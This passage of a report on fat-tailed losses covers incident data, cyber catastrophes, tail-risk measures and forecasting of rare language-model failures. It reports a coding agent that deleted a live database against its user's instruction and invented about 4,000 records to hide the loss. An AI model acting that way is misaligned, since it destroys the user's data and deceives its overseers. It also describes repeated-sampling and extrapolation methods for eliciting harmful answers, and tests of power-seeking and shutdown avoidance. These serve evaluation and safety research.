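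The two sides disagree more about which distribution fits than about the danger. Cirillo and Taleb's fit implies that about one in 260 epidemics with at least a thousand deaths kills more than a billion people. Corral's lognormal implies about one in 390. Cutting his lognormal off at the world's population gives a mean of about 11 million deaths, more than twice the sample average. An evaluator with data like these should distrust the sample average whichever of the two distributions they use.

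### The record of AI incidents

AI has no comparable list of losses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note that there are no histories of settled insurance claims yet for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They had to base their estimates of loss size on 31 public cases and on scenarios.

The broadest collection of evidence is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), an insurance report that compares an index of incidents involving leading AI models with an index of their use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over two years, although total incidents quadrupled.

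The indices combine many kinds of data, such as lawsuits, public incident databases and the number of messages sent to chatbots. Trout and colleagues warn that these data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. Incident counts also provide no information about the tail.

According to the report, the worst incidents seem to be causing larger losses. Its example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits. By the report's estimate, each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

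A rising maximum is weak evidence of a fatter tail, because the largest of many losses tends to exceed the largest of few. If the number of incidents quadruples, the typical maximum of Pareto losses with α = 1.1 rises 3.5-fold even if the distribution stays the same. The increase from a refund to tens of millions is far larger, but these are selected examples, and some of the amounts are claims that no court has confirmed. Trout and colleagues rightly say only that the loss distribution could become heavy-tailed if nobody controls the largest risks, and they don't fit a tail to past losses.

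Several of the report's authors have a commercial interest. Four of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the incident analysis. Others work for insurers and brokers, or for the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI insurer benefits if customers think the risk is serious enough to need insurance but manageable enough to be covered. This is a reason to check the indices independently, though the report describes their weaknesses openly.

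More incident data would help with familiar kinds of loss, but it would not cover catastrophes of a kind that has never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain the difficulty with a standard insurance model:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the random number of events and each Z is the size of one loss. Using the model requires a distribution for Z, and choosing one requires some idea of what could go wrong. They propose that one group of people write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each. American regulators already ask insurers to do the second part for terrorism. One exercise had them estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Such estimates are judgments about imagined events, so they can't confirm that a tail is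 fat, but they can include losses that no record contains.

### Cyber losses as a stand-in

Cyber insurers have more data, and their largest losses resemble AI losses in that a flaw in one widely used program can harm thousands of organisations at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (September 2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues tested whether the sizes of such events follow a power law.

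They started from insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and used a language model to identify which claims came from the same event. This gave more than 150 events with at least two victims each, covering over 5,000 claims. When they checked 600 labels by hand, they found four mistakes. Insurance payments are a poor measure of the largest losses, because a policy pays nothing for losses below its deductible and never more than its limit. They instead measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year.

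A power law passed Clauset and colleagues' plausibility test comfortably, with p = 0.52. The exponent of the density was 1.74, so α is 0.74, and events with at least ten times as many victims are about 5.5 times rarer. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. So the data are compatible with a fat tail but don't establish one.

To extrapolate, Henderson and colleagues refitted the law to 10,000 random resamples of their events. They compared future events with the largest in their data, the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, and assumed that an event of that size costs $2 billion. The last column below is that cost divided by the return period, the average time between events at least that large.

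| Size relative to MOVEit | Assumed cost | Mean return period | Standard deviation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years | $0.7 billion |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years | $1.0 billion |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years | $2.2 billion |

Henderson and colleagues find the $200 billion event reassuring, since two natural disasters of that size have occurred in the last 20 years. But the cost per year keeps rising down the table, as it always does when α is below 1. If the power law continued that far, the rarest events would account for most of the expected loss, which would depend mainly on where the power law stops. The standard deviations also show that five years of claims provide little information about events that happen once in centuries.

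The number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. Among the known catastrophes in the data, the faulty CrowdStrike security update of 2024 had the highest estimated cost, at $1.7 billion, but ranked third by victims. The tail of costs would be fatter than the tail of victims if cost grew faster than the number of victims, and thinner if it grew more slowly.

Applying these results to AI relies on an analogy, because the events in the study came from attacks and failures in ordinary software. The study used a language model only to sort the claims. The analogy is reasonable for a fault in a model that many companies use. It is much weaker for a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice, and it offers little guidance on threats such as an AI-designed pathogen, whose losses don't depend on how many businesses use a program.

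### What insurers exclude

According to Trout and colleagues, as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that were written for other purposes and neither mention AI risk nor include it in the premium. American consumers filed some 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, and many insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies in response. Some now offer explicit AI cover, but the terms are inconsistent.

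These exclusions show that insurers are worried, but they don't reveal the shape of the tail. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects enormous losses, because it has no past claims to base a price on, or because the old wording leaves it unclear what the policy covers. Some underwriters don't seem worried. In a survey of the Lloyd's of London market, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately.

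The limits Trout and colleagues foresee fit a fat tail better. They expect private insurers to provide some cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that, where they see a role for governments. They also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, since such failures could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. The limits are a forecast by people in the insurance business, based largely on experience with terrorism, nuclear and cyber insurance.

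### How AI losses could become fat-tailed

Without enough data to fit a tail, the best available evidence is the way in which losses arise. Many organisations rely on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of business deployments. Xu and colleagues show why this undermines insurance. Suppose that a common failure occurs with probability q and raises the average loss per customer by D. However many customers the insurer has, the standard deviation of its average loss never falls below

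D × √(q(1 − q)).

If a shared model has a 1% chance of a failure that costs each customer an extra $1 million, the standard deviation of the insurer's loss from that failure is about $100,000 per customer, whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Sharing a model creates rare, enormous losses, but it doesn't by itself create a power law, because the total loss can't exceed the number of customers times the harm to each.

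Losses that spread can produce a power law from quite ordinary ingredients. Suppose that the damage from a self-copying program starts at 1 and grows as e^(gt), and that engineers stop it at a random time T. If T is exponential with rate r, then

S(x) = P(e^(gT) > x) = P(T > ln x/g) = x^(−r/g),

so the losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = r/g. If the damage doubles every hour and engineers stop half of all outbreaks within an hour, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. If they stop half within 30 minutes, α is 2. Stopping half only within two hours makes α 0.5. The time to respond has a light tail in all three cases.

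Taleb describes the same effect for pandemics, where a thin-tailed growth rate can lead to a death toll with no finite mean. *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases* derives a power law across countries from similar arithmetic. The virus reached new countries at an exponential rate while cases grew exponentially within each, and the ratio of the two rates determined the exponent. Real growth slows when few victims remain or people react. Henderson and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread between companies in 2017. As the news got out, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers.

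Automated systems can also amplify one another's mistakes, as they did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to the US market regulators' joint report, a fund used a program to sell stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. One crash can't establish a distribution, but it shows that an enormous loss doesn't require an enormous mistake by anyone, so testing each program separately can miss the largest losses.

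A threshold, where a small change tips a system from safe to dangerous, is another possible source of a fat tail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system with a randomly varying parameter θ, which might represent its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. The loss is zero while θ is below a critical value θ₀, and the system jumps to a harmful state above it. Perrier argues that the losses then have a Pareto-like tail.

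His argument combines two cases with different consequences. In one, the loss is (θ − θ₀)^(−q), which grows without limit as θ approaches the threshold θ₀ from above. The loss exceeds x when θ is above θ₀ by less than x^(−1/q). The probability of that is roughly proportional to x^(−1/q), so the losses are fat-tailed with α = 1/q for almost any distribution of θ. This case requires the smallest crossings of the threshold to do the most damage, which seems odd for most kinds of harm.

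In the other case, the loss is (θ − θ₀)^q, so it grows as θ moves further past the threshold. A loss above x requires θ to exceed θ₀ + x^(1/q), so the loss has a power-law tail only if θ does. In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of θ − θ₀. If the loss is proportional to the jump and θ is normal, the loss has a lighter tail than a normal distribution. A threshold can therefore cause a sudden, large loss without causing a fat tail. Perrier has no data on which case describes real AI systems, if either does.

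### Keeping the tail thin

Engineers can limit the damage an AI system can do. An agent that can spend at most $1,000 can't lose more than $1,000 of its owner's money. But a million agents with the same fault could together lose $1 billion, so the limit has to cover total losses across agents. Permissions also have to restrict indirect harm, since an agent with no access to money can still delete a database or send a libellous email.

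Mistakes tend to do less damage when they can be reversed. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database after its user told it to make no changes, and then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. A user with a recent backup that the agent can't reach would lose some hours of work instead of the data. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades that had gone through at absurd prices, and most share prices had already recovered within half an hour.

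Xu and colleagues estimated how much targeted controls could reduce losses from coding agents. They took records of 1,000 real agent tasks, assigned a possible cost to each action, and simulated a human review or a restricted test environment whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of the control. In the simulation, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, with reviews in only about 19% of tasks. The 72% figure depends on assumptions about how costly each mistake would be and how much of the damage a control prevents. It also describes the worst 5% of ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't show that the controls would stop a one-in-a-million disaster.

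Small, separate deployments keep one failure from reaching everyone, provided that they fail independently. A hundred companies that each run their own agent on the same model share its faults, and an update can give them all a new fault on the same day. A provider can reduce this risk by releasing each update to 1% of customers first. A fault that shows up within a day then affects only those customers, but one that takes a month to appear may already have reached everyone.

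## Quantiles, expected shortfall and worst cases as measures of risk

When an evaluator can't rely on the mean loss, the usual alternatives, taken from finance and insurance, are a high quantile of the losses, the average of the worst losses, and the single worst loss. Which of them is useful depends on the tail, and the most informative one is often the hardest to estimate.

### Three systems with the same mean

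The value at risk at 5% is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most 5%. Banks usually call this the 95% value at risk. The expected shortfall at 5% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The worst case is the largest loss that can occur.

Suppose that three systems, C, D and E, cause the following losses in every 100 cases.

| System | Losses in 100 cases | Mean | Value at risk, 5% | Expected shortfall, 5% | Worst case |
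|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 64 of 0, 36 of 50 | 18 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 86 of 0, 9 of 50, 5 of 270 | 18 | 50 | 270 | 270 |
| E | 70 of 0, 20 of 10, 6 of 50, 3 of 100, 1 of 1,000 | 18 | 50 | 270 | 1,000 |

For system E, only four cases in 100 have losses above 50, but ten have losses above any given level from 10 to just under 50, so the value at risk is 50. The worst five cases are the loss of 1,000, the three losses of 100 and one of the six losses of 50. They total 1,350, so the expected shortfall, which is their average, is 270.

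Systems C, D and E have the same mean and the same value at risk. Expected shortfall distinguishes C from the other two, but only the worst case distinguishes D from E. The worst case would still be 1,000, however, if that loss occurred once in a billion cases.

E averages all the losses above 50 and just enough of the losses of 50 to make up 5% of cases. Averaging only the losses above 50 would give 325, and averaging all the losses of 50 or more would give 160. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that averaging the losses beyond the value at risk can produce an inconsistent measure when losses take discrete values, as they do here.

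Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that the 5% value at risk is the least one can lose in the worst 5% of cases. People often describe it as the most one can lose in those cases. Someone who sells insurance against an event with a 3% chance has a negative value at risk at 5%, because the premium is certain and the payout is too rare to affect the 5% quantile.

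### How far the average lies beyond the quantile

For a Pareto loss, the level that the loss exceeds with probability p is m p^(−1/α). Losses above any level x average αx/(α − 1), as an earlier section showed. Setting x equal to the value at risk gives

expected shortfall / value at risk = α/(α − 1), provided that α > 1.

The ratio is the same at every p. For an exponential loss, by contrast, the expected shortfall is always the value at risk plus the mean, so the ratio approaches 1 as the value at risk grows.

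| Distribution | Ratio at 1% | Ratio at 0.1% | Ratio at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Exponential | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3.6 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Pareto, α ≤ 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

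With normal or exponential losses, the ratio of the average loss beyond a quantile to the quantile itself approaches 1 at high quantiles, so a high quantile is nearly enough to measure the risk. With a Pareto loss at α = 1.1, the ratio is 11. For the lognormal with σ = 3.6 that Corral fitted to historical epidemics, the ratio also approaches 1 eventually, but for the worst 1% of losses it is higher than the Pareto's.

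When α is 1 or less, the expected shortfall is infinite at every level, but every quantile is finite. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that an analysis of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed systems, found distributions of this kind. The quantile is then the only usable measure of the three, but it does not show that the losses beyond it have an infinite average.

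The worst possible loss is infinite for every distribution in the table. The largest loss in a sample cannot replace it as a measure of risk, because it tends to grow with the sample size.

### Why value at risk can penalise diversification

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, list four conditions for a "coherent" measure of risk, which Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999:

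- If one position never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a certain loss of $1 raises the risk by $1.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Expected shortfall satisfies all four. Value at risk can violate the last, subadditivity, which expresses the idea that diversification doesn't add risk.

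Acerbi and colleagues give an example with two bonds. Each pays 100, except that it pays 70 with probability 3% and 90 with probability 2%, and the two bonds never default together. The average payment is 98.9, which is also the price. An investor can buy two units of one bond or one unit of each:

| Portfolio | Value at risk, 5% | Expected shortfall, 5% | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units of one bond | 17.8 | 41.8 | 57.8 |
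| One unit of each | 27.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Buying both bonds halves the worst loss but raises the chance of a payment of 70 from 3% to 6%. Because 6% is above the 5% cutoff, the 5% quantile now includes a default, and the value at risk goes up. With the same numbers, a company that judged its AI agents by value at risk would prefer two copies of one model to two models that fail at different times.

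For independent fat-tailed losses, whether value at risk is subadditive at high levels depends on α. By the principle of the single big jump, the total of two losses exceeds a high level x with probability about 2S(x). The value at risk of the total is therefore about 2^(1/α) times that of one loss. This is less than the sum of the two separate values at risk if α is above 1, and more if α is below 1. At α = 0.5, the total has about four times the value at risk of one loss, which is twice the sum.

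In that last case, value at risk correctly shows that pooling increases risk. When α is 0.5, the average of two independent losses exceeds a high level about 1.4 times as often as a single loss does. Emmer and colleagues think that value at risk's lack of subadditivity may not be a serious problem in many applications, as long as the losses have a finite variance. They consider it a more serious deficiency that value at risk doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it.

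### The Basel Committee's change of measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. For trading losses, it had relied on the 99% value at risk. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed replacing this with the 97.5% expected shortfall, and the committee revised the resulting framework in January 2019.

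The Basel Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall mainly because value at risk fails to capture "tail risk". The old rules had also encouraged banks to take such risks. A trader who sold protection against an event with a 0.5% chance collected the premium, but the possible payout didn't count towards the 99% value at risk. The 2008 crisis had shown that banks held too little capital for their trading losses, so the Committee also required them to calculate expected shortfall from a period of severe market stress.

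The Committee's stated reasons for changing to expected shortfall concern the tail. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) instead attributes the change to coherence, on the grounds that capital rules shouldn't penalise diversification. That is a good argument for expected shortfall, but it isn't among the Committee's stated reasons.

The Committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% because it expected the new measure to capture about as much risk there, with more stable results. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, compared the two. For normal losses, the 97.5% expected shortfall is only 1.005 times the 99% value at risk. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, it is 1.11 times as large. For a Pareto tail, the ratio is

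α/(α − 1) × 2.5^(−1/α),

which is 1.26 at α = 2 and 4.8 at α = 1.1. The change therefore made little difference for ordinary market losses. It would matter far more for losses with an infinite variance.

### The price of looking further into the tail

Danielsson and Zhou conclude that value at risk is the better measure in practice, because expected shortfall is harder to estimate. If k losses lie beyond the quantile and α is greater than 2, the relative standard errors are approximately

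1/(α√k) for value at risk, and

√(2(α − 1)/(α − 2)) / (α√k) for expected shortfall.

When the tail index α is 3, the relative standard error of expected shortfall is twice that of the corresponding quantile, so expected shortfall needs four times as much data for the same relative precision. As α falls towards 2, the standard error of expected shortfall grows without limit. In simulations, it took about half a century of daily data for the estimates to match the standard-error formulas.

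The difference is even larger at α = 1.1. If the mean loss is 1, the 1% value at risk is about 6 and the expected shortfall is about 66. A test with 1,000 losses usually estimates the value at risk to within about 30%. Its estimate of the expected shortfall, the average of the ten largest losses, is typically about 20, less than a third of the true value.

Danielsson and Zhou suggest that one might estimate expected shortfall by multiplying the value at risk by a small constant. This works if the tail index α is known and well above 1. But the constant is 6 at α = 1.2 and 11 at α = 1.1, and an estimate of α from a few dozen losses is too imprecise to distinguish between these two values.

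Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest (compare past forecasts with the losses that followed) than value at risk. A tester can check a 99% daily value at risk by counting the days when losses exceed it, which should be about ten in 1,000. Checking expected shortfall also requires the sizes of those ten or so losses, and one of them may dominate the average.

A forecaster scored by squared error does best, on average, by reporting the true mean. With absolute error, the best report is the true median, and other scores work the same way for other quantiles. No score does this for expected shortfall alone, which makes rival forecasts of it hard to rank. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, give scores that work if the forecaster reports expected shortfall and value at risk together. They also note that a regulator who only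 wants to test whether one model is correct doesn't need such a score.

Emmer and colleagues propose a simpler check, which replaces expected shortfall with the average of four quantiles. At the 95% level, these are the 95%, 96.25%, 97.5% and 98.75% quantiles. For a Pareto loss with α = 3, their average is 1.24 times the value at risk, reasonably close to the 1.5 times for expected shortfall itself. At α = 1.1, the average is 1.9 times the value at risk, while expected shortfall is 11 times. Emmer and colleagues also recommend inspecting the largest losses by hand, and at α = 1.1 the assessment would depend mostly on that inspection.

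None of these methods makes up for a shortage of extreme losses. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) simulated forecasters who get the value at risk right but understate the gap between it and the expected shortfall. The simulated losses had a tail exponent of 5, which is fairly thin for a fat tail. At the 99% level, detecting a forecaster who reported half the true gap took from 2,710 to more than 6,000 observations, depending on how much certainty the tester required. At the 99.9% level, 6,000 observations include only about six losses beyond the value at risk, which was too few to reliably detect even a forecaster who reported a tenth of the gap, except under the most lenient settings.

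Emmer and colleagues judge expected shortfall the best of the measures they compare, though they accept that it needs more data. Their judgment is reasonable for a bank with decades of prices and an α of 3 or more. For a new AI system with a handful of recorded losses, an estimate of expected shortfall may reflect the largest loss in the sample more than the system's underlying risk.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

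In a 2009 argument about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman claimed that a fat tail can undermine cost-benefit analysis as a whole. Suppose future consumption will be e^(−X) times today's, so that a larger X means a poorer future. His "dismal theorem" combines three premises.

One premise is that X has a fat tail. Weitzman derived this from people's limited knowledge of X rather than from records of disasters. Even if X is normal, people have to estimate its spread from limited data, and averaging over the plausible spreads gives a Student t distribution, which has a fat tail. Another premise is that an extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In a standard economic model, it is worth e^(ηX) times as much in the future as today, where η measures aversion to risk. The last premise is that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

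The expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is then E[e^(ηX)]. This is the moment generating function of X at η, which is infinite for every heavy-tailed X by definition. This leads to the absurd conclusion that society should give up almost everything it has today to secure one more dollar for the future.

Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. A floor under consumption makes the result finite, but the result then depends on where the floor is set. The following invented example assumes that η = 2, that consumption stays the same with probability 99%, and that X exceeds x with probability 0.01/x³ for every x ≥ 1.

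| Lowest possible consumption, relative to today's | Chance of falling that far | Expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,200 | $1.24 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 9,800 | $2.79 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 33,000 | $41 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 78,000 | about $1,550 |

No data could tell an economist which row to use, yet the answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition is hard to believe, because it implies that people would pay almost anything to remove the tiniest chance of total ruin, and they evidently don't.

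This reply removes the infinity, but every figure in the table is finite and still depends on the floor. Expected shortfall has the same weakness when α is below 1. Henderson and colleagues estimated α = 0.74 for cyber events. At that value, a cap on losses makes the expected shortfall finite, but raising a high cap tenfold roughly doubles it. Anyone who reports such a figure should therefore report the cap and the reason for it.

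### What an AI evaluation can report

A tail measure can show a difference that accuracy and the mean do not, as with the invented systems A and B from the first section. The 1% value at risk for the cost of an error is 10 for A and 1 for B, which makes B look safer, but the 1% expected shortfall is 10 for A and about 901 for B. However, this calculation uses B's true distribution. A test with a thousand errors would almost certainly not include B's rare, enormous error, and the tester would then estimate B's expected shortfall at 1.

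If losses have a known maximum, a tester can bound the expected shortfall without knowing the distribution. When losses are never negative, the worst 1% of cases can't contribute more than the whole mean, so their average is at most 100 times the mean. Suppose a system completes 100,000 independent trials without a failure, only failures cost anything, and no failure can cost more than $1 million. By the rule of three, the mean loss is at most $30 per trial with 95% confidence, so the 1% expected shortfall is at most $3,000 with the same confidence.

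*R-BED*, the evaluation framework from November 2026, allows value at risk or expected shortfall only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise, the evaluator reports stress scenarios and bounds. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event, its assumptions and the resulting loss, and doesn't need a probability. For a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, the scenario might assume that the payment check fails on a Friday evening and the agent pays 4,000 false refunds of $250 before anyone notices, for a loss of $1 million.

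The framework requires at least one scenario for every severe or irreversible harm on its list, and for any system with authority to act at scale, even if the expected loss is low. The scenarios must cover failures of shared components. This requirement is also useful where a loss distribution exists, because Yamai and Yoshiba found in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk under Market Stress* that even expected shortfall may miss the tendency of assets to crash together.

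*R-BED* also doesn't assume in its bounds that safeguards fail independently unless there is evidence that they do. Two independent safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time would fail together 2% of the time. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* uses the highest possible figure, 10%.

In the framework's invented example, a refund agent passes 25 tests in which someone tries to force through a payment above its limit. The upper bound on its failure rate is still 13.7%, above the 10% maximum the evaluators had set in advance, so the safety claim remains unresolved. After engineers add a check outside the model, the agent passes 60 tests and the bound falls to 6%. Even then, the agent gets only a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, partly because there is no evidence yet from realistic use.

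*R-BED* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. Its rule against invented tail figures is still sound, because a precise-looking expected shortfall based on a few dozen losses can mislead more than no figure. But choosing a scenario raises a milder form of Weitzman's problem. A developer who prefers a smaller number can assume that someone notices the false refunds on Saturday morning. Because the assumptions are listed, an outsider can at least recalculate the loss for a whole week.

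## Testing language models for failures rarer than the test

A stress scenario doesn't measure how probable the failure is. Researchers have found ways to estimate this probability for some language model failures that are too rare to turn up in a test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts (the texts a model responds to), while deployed models process billions a day. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine a chatbot that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of including no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

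Evaluators can forecast failures in use that are too rare to appear in a test by extrapolating from the near-failures that do appear. They can also use importance sampling, which deliberately makes failures common in the test and then corrects the estimated failure rate for that change.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer.

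Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' training. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then drew 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

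| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, and nearly as safe as Phi-4, when judged by single answers, but the three differ widely in safety when judged by 10,000 answers. All five models tested are fairly small open models, so the percentages may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

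The judge can also make mistakes, and testing each request many times makes at least one mistake more likely. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if the model had always refused. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was much more reliable than that, at least on that model's answers. False alarms therefore probably explain only a small part of the results for the two Llama models.

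### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that an answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. This probability is informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test, because a prompt with p = 0.01 is much more likely to cause a failure than one with p = 10^(−12).

A tester can measure such small probabilities when looking for one particular answer. The probability of that answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the model calculates anyway, so the tester doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the answer.

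The riskiest prompt among a million is usually riskier than the riskiest among a thousand. To forecast how much riskier, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p, and it goes from minus infinity to infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. A forecast of the score can therefore never translate into a probability above 1. They assume that the survival function of the score is close to exponential at high values, so that

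ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

This is the case ξ = 0 of the generalised Pareto law from extreme value theory. To make a forecast, the tester

1. calculates the scores of all m test prompts and keeps the ten highest;
2. estimates S for each of them from its rank, with i/(m + 1) for the i-th highest;
3. fits a straight line to the ten points, which gives a and b;
4. sets S = 1/n for a deployment of n prompts and solves for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a;
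5. converts the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

In an invented example, the line passes through p = 10^(−12) for one prompt in 100 and p = 10^(−8) for one in 1,000. The exponent shrinks from 12 to 8, a factor of 1.5, and along the line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest prompt | Its elicitation probability |
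|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.32 | 10^(−12) |
| 1,000 | −2.91 | 10^(−8) |
| 10,000 | −2.51 | 0.000005 |
| 100,000 | −2.10 | 0.0003 |
| 1 million | −1.70 | 0.004 |
| 100 million | −0.89 | 0.09 |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure. But this forecast implies that a deployment with 100 million prompts would include a prompt that causes a failure about 9% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

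The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the company's own models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They calculated how likely each of four models was to give one particular harmful answer to each prompt. They then used the probabilities for 100, 500 or 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

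They compared this with a simpler forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so relies mostly on ordinary prompts. They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every prompt once. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

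| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

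The line was better than the normal distribution at avoiding underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. It underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if every single prompt is nearly safe. For n prompts it is

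1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this is more than 99.99%.

A developer cares whether the model gives any useful instructions, and a particular answer is only a stand-in for that. Jones and colleagues therefore also drew 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability of such an answer would exceed 0.5.

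They also tested multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The line had an average error of 0.05 in the probability of the worse option, compared with 0.12 for the normal distribution. Its advantage was smaller when no test prompt had made the worse option more likely than not, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. Developers most need a forecast in these cases.

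None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation on a log-log plot. That is optimistic, since going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, and the line depends on ten scores.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

The forecast assumes that the scores have an exponential tail. This assumption describes how failure probabilities vary between prompts and doesn't imply that the resulting losses are or aren't fat-tailed.

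Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast is too low if the scores have a heavier tail than the exponential, and too high if they have a lighter one. Even with an exactly exponential tail, random variation in the ten highest scores makes the forecast somewhat too high on average. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low.

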